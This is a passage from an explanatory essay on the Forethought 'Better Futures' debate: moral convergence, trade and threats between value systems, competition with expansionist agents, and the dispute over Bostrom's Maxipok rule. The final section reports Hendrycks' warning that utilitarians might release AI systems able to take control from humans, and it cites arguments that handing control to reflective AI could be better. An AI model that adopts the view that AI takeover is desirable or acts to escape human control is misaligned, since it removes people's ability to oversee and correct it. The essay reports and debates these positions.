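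The essay considers three cases. In the first, most people come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. In the second, only a minority does so, and it trades with everyone else. In the third, nobody aims at the good, so it could arise only as a by-product of other aims.

### Would most people come to agree?

Agreement would not be enough, because people would also have to want whatever turns out to be best. Someone who fights poverty has this motive if they would switch causes on learning that another was better, but not if they simply care about the poor. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and bringing it about.

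Past moral progress seems to support the view that people would correct a mediocre future. Over the last few centuries, most countries have abolished slavery, extended the vote and improved the position of women. The World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge, their people become more secular and care more about self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

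Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this weak evidence. People with modern values will naturally find that history has moved towards the right ones. They quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of someone on a beach at sunset who sees a line of glints on the water pointing straight at them and marvels at their luck. The trend may also have causes that will not last. If liberal values spread because liberal societies had stronger economies, they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. Pressure to conform also changes beliefs. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

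Some changes look like progress on one moral view and decline on another. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so a total utilitarian might count smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. Many past reforms came about because the victims organised and protested. Chickens and people who will never exist cannot do that, and digital minds may not if their makers design them never to complain.

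People may agree today partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. If each step moves a view by about one unit, two people will typically be 14 units apart after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

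This model assumes that arguments do not pull people towards any particular view, which optimists dispute. If each step also closes 1 per cent of the gap between a person's view and the correct one, two people will typically end up only about ten units apart, however long they continue. A reader called OscarD made a similar point in response to *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay. OscarD argued that a few people who seek the truth could slowly change everyone else's morality. Moorhouse replied that worse views might spread more easily than better ones, even among people who reason well.

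Whether such a pull exists depends partly on whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, very different people might discover them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the moral truth to seem strange, even alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people to act, people may avoid learning anything that would require great sacrifices. Otherwise, they may accept the truth but ignore it, like many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

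If there are no such facts, and each person can only go by their own ideal reflection, nothing guarantees that two people will reach the same view. To agree, even two classical utilitarians would have to settle on the same experiences and the same kinds of brain or computer to produce them, which the essay compares to picking the same needle out of an enormous haystack. Some readers replied that, after reflection, they would still want people like them to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

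The haystack argument matters most on fussy views, since rough agreement could be enough on easygoing ones.

### Better advice, and the will to take it

Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. AI systems may eventually reason about ethics much better than people. They could also correct the factual mistakes behind many moral disputes, as when two people disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulations of how their own views would develop over millions of years.

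But people would still have to want the results of reflection. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that endless reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. Conclusions that take millions of years to reach may also be impossible to explain quickly. The essay's example is explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

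The advice might also be poor. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued that AI may be unusually weak at philosophy, because training requires either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. AI systems might then become better at making bad arguments persuasive than at finding good ones. Another participant expected AI to speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophy needs no slow experiments, but conceded that this would not help if AI could not do philosophy properly.

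### What very rich people would buy

Great wealth might change how people behave even if advice does not. A second house usually adds less to someone's life than the first, but there is nearly always another person to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this with a quasilinear utility function,

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what someone spends on themselves, y is what they spend on moral ends, and f flattens out as x grows.

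Suppose f(x) = k ln x, with k equal to $1 million. An extra dollar spent on oneself is worth k/x, and an extra dollar spent on moral ends is always worth 1. People therefore spend only on themselves until x reaches $1 million, and give away everything above that. Someone with $500,000 gives nothing, someone with $2 million gives half, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9 per cent. If AI makes decision-makers millions of times richer, even a weak concern for others could determine how they use nearly all their resources.

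However, the surplus goes to whichever want fades most slowly, and that want need not be moral. Some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Others might want larger works of art than their rivals have. To include such a want, add spending on monuments, z, so that

U = f(x) + y + 1.01z.

The whole surplus now goes to monuments, because each dollar spent on them is worth slightly more than a dollar spent on moral ends. Even if the surplus went to moral ends, those ends might be mistaken, as when a rich believer funds a harmful ideology.

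Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. But they reinvest most of the income, so giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, unless the reinvested money eventually goes to selfish uses.

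People who prefer monuments might still agree to pay for something better. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a follow-up from February 2026, describes goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on their own monuments at 1, and a dollar that anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.001. Acting alone, everyone builds monuments. But if a million people agree to contribute a dollar each, each person gives up 1 and gains 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. If only a hundred people take part, each gains 0.1, and the agreement isn't worth making. Forethought therefore recommends distributing power widely, with taxation as a way to coordinate. Coordination would not help if people's values had diverged so far that they no longer shared any moral aims.

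### Trade between people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. The people aiming at the good could be a small minority, perhaps as few as one in a million. A multimillionaire who badly wants Roman coins showing Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with only a tiny share of the world's wealth, because their current owners care less about them. People could make similar bargains for moral reasons.

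Suppose there are 10 nearby star systems and 990 distant ones, and two groups each own half of both kinds. The preservers want to keep the nearby systems in their natural state and have no interest in the distant ones. The utilitarians want to fill as many systems as possible with happy lives and do not mind where. Each group starts with half of what it wants. If the utilitarians trade their 5 nearby systems for the preservers' 495 distant ones, the preservers get everything they want and the utilitarians get 990 of the 1,000 systems.

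Groups could also trade because they differ in patience or willingness to take risks. Superintelligent AI might find more of these deals and make them impossible to break.

The exchange works because the preservers are easy to satisfy. If both groups wanted every system for incompatible purposes, each would stay at 50 per cent however they exchanged systems. They could both gain only from a use that appealed to both. For example, one group might want bliss and the other wisdom. If a society with both were worth 80 per cent as much to each group as its own ideal, they could build it everywhere and each get 80 per cent. If it were worth less than half as much, they would do better to keep their own shares.

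Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that two linear views would often find a single use of resources that satisfies both, because each probably has a very particular idea of the best use. Views that look alike may have the least to trade. For example, people who worship different gods can't satisfy each other with a single act of worship, but either group could bargain with environmentalists.

If the correct view is linear and has nothing to gain from trade, how much value it achieves depends on the resources its holders start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear preferences. If only people with linear preferences wanted most of the resources, and they shared them equally, altruists would control about 1 per cent. Even that figure assumes the altruists agree with each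 other.

Agreement is easier to reach early, because people who still lack ordinary goods may accept them in a bargain, and people who have not yet reflected do not know which side they will take in later disputes. This conflicts with the case for waiting until people understand value better.

### How the gains disappear

If the preservers are indifferent to suffering, then instead of selling their 495 distant systems, they can threaten to fill them with suffering unless the utilitarians give up the 5 nearby ones. The table shows what each group achieves as a percentage of the most it could achieve, counting a miserable system as exactly as bad as a happy one is good.

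| What happens | Preservers | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps what it has | 50% | 50% |
| They exchange systems | 100% | 99% |
| The utilitarians give in to the threat | 100% | 49.5% |
| The preservers carry out the threat | 50% | 0.5% |
| A majority bans the lives the utilitarians want to create | 50% | 0% |

The preservers do as well from a successful threat as from an honest exchange, but the utilitarians lose half of what they would have had.

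A threat that someone carries out can be worse still if bads weigh more than goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats and everything else goes well. That future is worth 0.99 − 0.01w, where w is the weight of bads relative to goods. Its value is 0.98 if bads and goods count equally, but falls below zero if bads count a hundred times as much. With MacAskill's tentative weights of four to ten, its value is between 0.95 and 0.89. People would have to spend about 10 per cent of resources on carrying out threats at a weight of four, or 4.5 per cent at a weight of ten, to bring the future's value below 0.5. Bounded views that count goods and bads separately can be far more sensitive to such threats.

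The law punishes some kinds of blackmail, but it does not stop a person from asking for money by saying they will be unhappy without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure that different groups would accept a system that reliably prevented value-destroying threats, and they say they have not studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because knowing about threats can make people more likely to use them.

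A majority could also ban something it barely values but a minority values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the present-day example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit.

Concentrating power also makes it less likely that people with the correct view will have anything to trade. Suppose that a tenth of people hold the correct view, and that trade would let any group with a tenth of the power achieve 90 per cent of the possible value. If everyone shares power equally, the future achieves that 90 per cent. If one randomly chosen person has all the power, there is a one in ten chance that they hold the correct view and achieve the full value. Otherwise nobody with the correct view has anything to trade. Counting those futures as worth nothing, the expected value is 10 per cent. OscarD gave this explanation in the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary,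 and MacAskill confirmed that it was the intended argument. Actual rulers may also have worse values than a random person.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if society can prevent destructive threats, trade should lead to a mostly-great future unless the correct view is linear. They think that if people carry out threats on even a modest scale, a mostly-great future is likely only on a bounded view that combines goods and bads and does not weigh bads very heavily.

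### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

A great future might come about as a by-product of people pursuing their own interests. Markets have made humanity much richer, although hardly anyone has worked to enrich the whole world. Similarly, wings evolved more than once because they helped animals reproduce, without any animal trying to evolve them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe assumptions that would make this plausible: the value of the future is everyone's total wellbeing, and people who have a good experience tend to recognise its value directly. Everyone might then seek out the same excellent experiences and fill the world with them. But the best experiences might require minds so unlike ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create happy strangers, and may give them reason to create digital servants with poor lives.

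Some intrinsically valuable things might be useful for almost any goal. If knowledge is good in itself, a future in which people seek it for other purposes will be better for it. But someone who buys books only to learn from them will own fewer than someone who loves owning books. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that value produced in this way could make the future very good in absolute terms, but probably not mostly great.

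### Competition with values that only expand

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, examined whether people with good values, even if there were many of them, might lose out to rivals willing to sacrifice everything else for power. Carlsmith expects human workers to become uncompetitive with AI at almost every kind of work. But human values could survive if AI systems worked on people's behalf, much as a security guard protects children because their parents want them safe.

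Some competition is bad for everyone involved. For example, groups racing to settle space might waste vast resources by going faster than any of them would like. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races, because all the groups would gain from an agreement to slow down.

The harder problem is that some values might help their holders win. The strategy-stealing assumption holds that having good values does not put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. A utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources in the same way and use them differently at the end. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The paperclip machine would agree to ban this because it needs the galaxy for paperclips,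 but the locust has no reason to agree.

The importance of a small speed advantage depends on physics. Suppose locusts set out ten years after a group of colonists but travel 1 per cent faster. They catch up after about 1,000 years, long before anyone could reach another large galaxy. But if both travel so close to the speed of light that the locusts are only one part in a billion faster, the colonists keep their lead for about ten billion years.

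It also matters whether locusts could seize systems that others had already settled. One commenter on the talk gave an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Someone replied that the most efficient structures in space might be too slow to avoid attack.

Less extreme rivals could also have an advantage. They might lie when good agents would not, or avoid spending resources on protecting fragile human bodies. They might also refuse to pause for moral reflection. Any group that did pause would fall behind in a race to launch spacecraft, so competition could leave people without the time they need to reach agreement.

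Selection may sometimes favour better values. People who care about future generations tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow, as the single-minded uploads' share does in Bostrom's account of evolution. But patient people can also be selfish or mistaken, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that selection would have too little time to work if people soon made the most important decisions permanent.

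The usual remedy is to restrict competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create locusts or by limiting the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because the necessary control could turn into tyranny or stagnation, but concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control. Carlsmith also gives two reasons for hope. It is a little unfair to pick the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, because that rival may never arise. And locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, so a world full of them might at least contain consciousness.

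### If a mediocre society would usually improve

In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, Carl Shulman suggested that the most valuable futures to protect are those in which better knowledge, better bargaining and greater wealth reliably lead people to get things right. Bostrom similarly hoped that good enough civilisations would approach the best track. If they are right, mediocre societies would mostly be temporary and would hardly need a separate category. The priority would be to prevent disruptions, such as a permanent dictatorship that begins with terrible values.

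Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument. They compare a world in which people, AIs and aliens would broadly converge on the good with one in which almost nobody converges with anyone else. In the second world, suppose you have a billionth of all power and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. Increasing your power a hundredfold would add about one part in a million to that value. In the first world, suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add the same amount, and they think a dedicated person could raise it by more. They therefore advise people to act mainly as though broad convergence is possible, and not to seek power for themselves.

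Whether mediocre societies are temporary depends on how quickly they improve compared with how quickly they become permanent. If a mediocre society has a chance c each century of moving onto a near-best path and a chance k of locking itself in, and both changes are final, it improves in time with probability

c/(c + k).

If a mediocre society had a 10 per cent chance of improving in each period and a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, 91 per cent of such societies would eventually improve. If both chances were 1 per cent, only half would. Optimists therefore need societies to improve faster than technologies and agreements can make them permanent, or need those agreements to leave room for later reflection and trade.

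Moorhouse and MacAskill have become moderately more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. In their summary, he credits partial convergence and trade with keeping the figure comfortably above 1 per cent, at least setting aside the risk of astronomical suffering.

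An average in this range is a poor guide to how common mediocre futures are. It could mean a 7.5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and almost nothing otherwise, in which case the future's value depends almost entirely on whether convergence or trade succeeds. It could also mean a certainty of a future worth 0.075, in which humanity survives with a small part of what it could have had.

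## The dispute over treating mediocre futures separately, 2025 to 2026

If a surviving humanity can expect only 5 to 10 per cent of the value within its reach, it stands to lose far more through mediocrity than through a moderate risk of disaster. MacAskill used this comparison in August 2025 to argue for a new priority, and in January 2026 he and Guive Assadi directly criticised Bostrom's Maxipok rule. Some critics replied that survival still matters more, and others that aiming for the best possible future may endanger survival.

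### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without ending up in a future of roughly zero value. F, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if it does, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. In his example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which are close to his own views, so the expected value is 0.08.

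If people removed every threat to survival, S would rise to 1 and the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points. If they instead made every surviving future as good as it could feasibly be, F would rise to 1 and the expected value to 0.80, a gain of 72 points. The second problem is 36 times as large. In general the two gains are F(1 − S) and S(1 − F), so the ratio is

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)].

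This exceeds 1 whenever S is greater than F. It is also very sensitive to both numbers.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio | Ratio for a gain of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

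The last column compares raising F by one percentage point with raising S by the same amount. Nobody can perfect either factor, so this is often the more useful comparison. With MacAskill's figures, raising F from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the risk of not surviving.

The bottom row represents someone who thinks disaster is almost certain. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for such people. But if F is 0.1, survival is the larger problem only for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 90 per cent. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), which announced his series, one reader said that people grow more pessimistic about controlling advanced AI the longer they study it. Another replied that pessimists are more likely to enter the field, and that people who reject their arguments have little reason to publish.

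Other readers objected that surviving one century is not enough, because humanity could still die out in the next. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally. If L is the chance of surviving all later dangers, the expected value becomes S × L × F, and L cancels out when the two are compared. He expected work on raising L to mostly resemble work on flourishing, such as helping people make wiser decisions. One reader thought that settling other planets would protect humanity better than wiser decisions would.

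### What counts as surviving

"Surviving" in this model means reaching a future whose value is not near zero. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Phil Trammell, counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future worth 0.0005 is therefore a failure to survive, even if people are alive in it, while one worth 0.002 is a success.

Moving the line between survival and catastrophe can reverse the argument. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 72 per cent chance of a pleasant future worth 0.01 and an 8 per cent chance of a near-best future worth 0.91. The chance of survival, S, is then 0.8 and the expected value of the future given survival, F, is 0.1, so flourishing is the larger problem by 36 to 1. If someone instead counts any future worth less than 0.02 as an existential catastrophe, as many readers of Bostrom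 would, the pleasant futures become failures to survive. S falls to 0.08, F rises to 0.91, and survival becomes the larger problem by more than 100 to 1. The possible futures are the same in both cases, and the most valuable thing to do is still to turn futures worth 0.01 into futures worth 0.91.

The model also treats the two factors as unrelated, although a world that needs saving may be in poor shape generally. In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and an F of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and an F of 0.01. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and F is 0.1. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95 per cent. The future they save is therefore worth 0.019 on average, about a fifth of the 0.1 average across both worlds.

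One reader thought the correlation could run the other way. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also produced much of humanity's progress, so a world that only just survives might be unusually dynamic. MacAskill doubted that the historical benefits of competition would continue after AGI, because faster scientific and economic growth would no longer set a society apart. He said he felt torn about how far to centralise power.

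The model also assumes that F is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant expected future people to be so different from us that the future would be neutral on average. F would then be about zero, and saving the future would gain nothing. Another reader of MacAskill's announcement considered flourishing the safer aim because survival might lead to vast numbers of suffering digital minds. But any particular attempt to promote flourishing might backfire, for example if rights for digital minds left humans powerless.

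### Neglect and tractability

The size of a problem matters less if many people are already working on it or if nobody can solve it. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. They spend far less than that, but fear could lead them to spend more once the danger became obvious. Hardly anyone wants as strongly to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. The supplement's guess is that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

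MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position, and the reason he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on aligning AI, but rules about digital minds or distant galaxies would need governments to agree, perhaps against the interests of their own citizens. Many of these questions will also arise only after AI is very advanced, when today's work may be irrelevant. And a new field takes years to develop, so superintelligence might arrive first.

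But work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade earlier, when there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate to. MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical themselves. Early research and new organisations changed that, and the two expect something similar for work on mediocre futures. People could begin with smaller versions of the problems, such as who owns the minerals in an asteroid or which values current AI systems should have.

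The supplement includes a guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. It also includes an estimate that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem. Taken at face value, these figures would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable, far more than MacAskill claims. His modest conclusion therefore reflects doubt about the guesses, especially the one about tractability.

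### Splitting an action's effect in two

*Beyond Existential Risk*, the January paper by MacAskill and Assadi, compares individual actions instead of whole problems. Let Pb be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does nothing useful, and Kb the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. Px and Kx are the same quantities if the person takes action x. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the action changes expected value by PxKx − PbKb, which equals

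(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the part that comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from making futures without catastrophe better or worse.

Existential and trajectory impact can conflict, as in the paper's Strong World Government case, where the government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but lowers all later value by 5 per cent. If Kb is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a net effect of −0.04. The government would be worth having only if it lowered the value of the future by less than 1 per cent.

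Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that one such case does not refute a rule of thumb, in a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. Before discarding Maxipok, Cotton-Barratt wanted practical guidance for finding better actions and some reason to expect people who followed it to do better. Another reader thought Maxipok would be easier to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia could all promise not to end the world without agreeing on how it should be run.

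MacAskill and Assadi argued against a more precise version of Maxipok, which applies to the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. It holds that any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieved 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

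They argue that this would follow from a claim they call Dichotomy, together with some modest assumptions. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one at or near zero value and the other at some high value, with very little probability in between, and that no action can move a future outside both clusters.

One of those assumptions is that people can "meaningfully" change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose futures in the good cluster are worth between 0.95 and 0.97, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching that cluster, and all other futures are worth zero. Moving every good future from the bottom of the cluster to the top would add 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to expected value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add less than 0.01. So even under a fairly strict Dichotomy, existential risk comes first only if people can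 change its probability by a lot relative to the width of the clusters.

### Could the best uses of resources be a thousand times better?

Dichotomy would be plausible if nearly all good enough societies converged on the best one, or if value had a low upper limit, but MacAskill and Assadi reject both arguments. They take more seriously the possibility that the best uses of matter and energy are vastly better than all the others. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, uses "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled the universe with valorium would be so good that any other would be nearly worthless by comparison.

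Their claim, which they call "extremity of the best", is about how future people are likely to use resources, given what we know now. It compares the average value of two groups of uses. The first group contains every use that produces positive value but is less than 90 per cent as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The second contains uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the very best. The claim is true if the first group's average is less than a thousandth of the second's.

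The claim is false if even a few other uses come fairly close to the best one. Suppose the best use is worth 1 and ordinary uses are worth 0.0001. If one in a hundred of the remaining uses is worth 0.1, their average is about 0.0011, and the claim fails.

The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't support the claim either, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements. General Motors reliably makes cars, even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car. Some future people will probably try to create as much value as they can, which makes the best uses of matter more likely than chance would suggest. Physical limits on computation probably cap how good those uses can be. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, would not by itself establish the claim, because the result depends on exactly how heavy the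 tail is.

Some evidence suggests that experiences differ enormously in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. If "a few" means five, the bliss would be about 60 million times as good as his ordinary life, second for second. In a preliminary survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. But it takes ten successive doublings to reach a factor of a thousand, and a gap between two memorable events is only weak evidence about the best possible experiences.

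Research on perception gives some evidence against the claim. Under Weber–Fechner laws, the felt strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. If each tenfold increase in a stimulus adds one unit of feeling, raising the feeling from one unit to a thousand would require a stimulus 10^999 times as strong. Pleasant feelings may follow a similar pattern. However, such a law could hold within each kind of experience even if some kinds are far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either could be many times better than eating ice cream.

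MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to imagine ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of their lives. They then ask whether readers would trade those years for three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the decade. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than the best of their own life should accept. Most people would probably refuse, or at least hesitate.

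That may show only that people cannot imagine the best experiences. Evolution did not design humans for happiness, and it may have made pain more extreme than joy because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can gain nothing comparable so quickly. Differently designed minds might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. The question is even harder on other theories of value, because nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people should be agnostic about the claim.

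### Divided resources and divided opinion

Even if valorium exists, the future need not be all or nothing. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and only some of them might produce it. If producers control a share s of all resources and everyone else uses theirs a thousandth as well, the future is worth

s + (1 − s)/1,000.

A share of 30 per cent gives a value of about 0.30, and 60 per cent gives about 0.60. Giving better moral views slightly more influence before the division could therefore improve the future slightly, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

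One reader thought that dividing resources among very many groups would instead support Dichotomy. Suppose each group has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing valorium. With ten equal groups, the total share producing it has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, so the future could turn out quite well or very badly. With ten thousand, the standard deviation is only 0.3 points, so practically every future that avoids extinction is a mediocre lock-in worth about 0.10. Influencing one group would then achieve little, but raising the 10 per cent chance for all the groups at once, for example through better moral education before they separated, would still improve the whole future.

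MacAskill and Assadi's other general reply is that someone who is unsure whether futures form two clusters or spread out evenly should expect a mixture, which puts some probability in the middle. They admit that this is too quick, because if the best futures would be a thousand times better in worlds where Dichotomy is true, those worlds would dominate the calculation even for someone who thought them unlikely. But this objection depends on comparing value across moral views in a way that seems to lead to fanaticism.

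Maxipok might also be right if the effects of everything except catastrophe fade over time. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only extinction had permanent effects, people should try to keep civilisation going rather than prevent existential catastrophes in general. There would then be little long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, because it would not end civilisation.

### How fragile value has to be

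The case for working on flourishing depends on F being low, and one reason to think it is low is that small moral mistakes can destroy most of a future's value. But the more value they destroy, the closer every flawed future comes to being worth nothing. If they destroy enough, all flawed futures are existential catastrophes, which Bostrom's original category already covers.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives an example of this but does not draw that conclusion. It suggests that if the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. Sixty-six independent factors that average 0.5 would be enough to produce that figure. Work on flourishing would then be astronomically more important than work on survival. But a future worth 10^−20 is far below the supplement's threshold of 0.001,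 so it counts as a failure to survive. If most futures are like that, S is tiny, and the advantage of working on flourishing disappears from the model.

Suppose that each serious and lasting flaw multiplies the value of the future by the same factor. The table shows how many flaws leave a future in the middle range, from 0.1 to 0.9, where the older definitions work worst. It also shows how many take the future below each of two possible thresholds for catastrophe.

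| Value left after one flaw | Flaws that leave a middling future | Flaws needed to fall below 0.1 | Flaws needed to fall below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 to 21 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 1 to 6 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | None | 1 | 3 |

If a typical flaw removes a third or a half of a future's value, a civilisation can make several mistakes and still end up between near-best and catastrophic. A separate category for mediocre futures is most useful in this case, because people who look only for catastrophes would miss most of the loss. If a single flaw removes 95 per cent of the value, no future falls in that middle range. Preventing a permanent common-sense utopia with one such flaw is then a way of following Maxipok, although people who associate existential risk with pandemics and hostile machines may need reminding of this.

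Cotton-Barratt finds something close to the second picture plausible. In his weaker version of Dichotomy, most lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it could have had. He allows exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

That exception matters more as value becomes more fragile. When value is extremely fragile, a uniform civilisation can only be excellent or nearly worthless, but a divided one can still be worth 0.2 or 0.5 overall because some regions can be excellent while others are nearly worthless. If valorium exists, most of the remaining middling futures are ones in which a few groups got things right and never gained more than their original share.

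### Would aiming for the best endanger survival?

If an action raised F from 0.1 to 0.2 but cut the chance of survival from 80 to 50 per cent, its existential impact would be −0.03 and its trajectory impact +0.05. The expected value of the future would still rise from 0.08 to 0.10. One reader of MacAskill's announcement saw this implication and was persuaded to favour flourishing a little more.

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of far more wellbeing. If AI systems could get more pleasure than people from the same resources, a utilitarian trying to maximize wellbeing would give them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of resources. He also notes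 that a universe of blissful machines without any humans would hardly count as an existential catastrophe if all that matters is intelligent life that began on Earth.

His most relevant example is a public vote to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might call this a lock-in that loses most of the future's value, and be tempted to release AI systems that could take control. He names two people connected with Forethought. Matthew Adelstein, who has worked there, argued that handing control to philosophically reflective AI systems would make a near-best world more likely. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow, wrote that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, though Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

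Hendrycks has little evidence that anyone would act this way. He relies partly on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. He also lists friendships and marriages between people at AI companies and leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

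Readers of *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post that recommended the essay, replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction, and that a utilitarian might also want humans to stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing or suffer. One reader thought it unfair to reject impartiality because of an unwelcome conclusion, since slave owners would also have disliked its conclusions. Another pointed out that anyone who wanted a universe of happy machines would still have to solve alignment first, because a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal.

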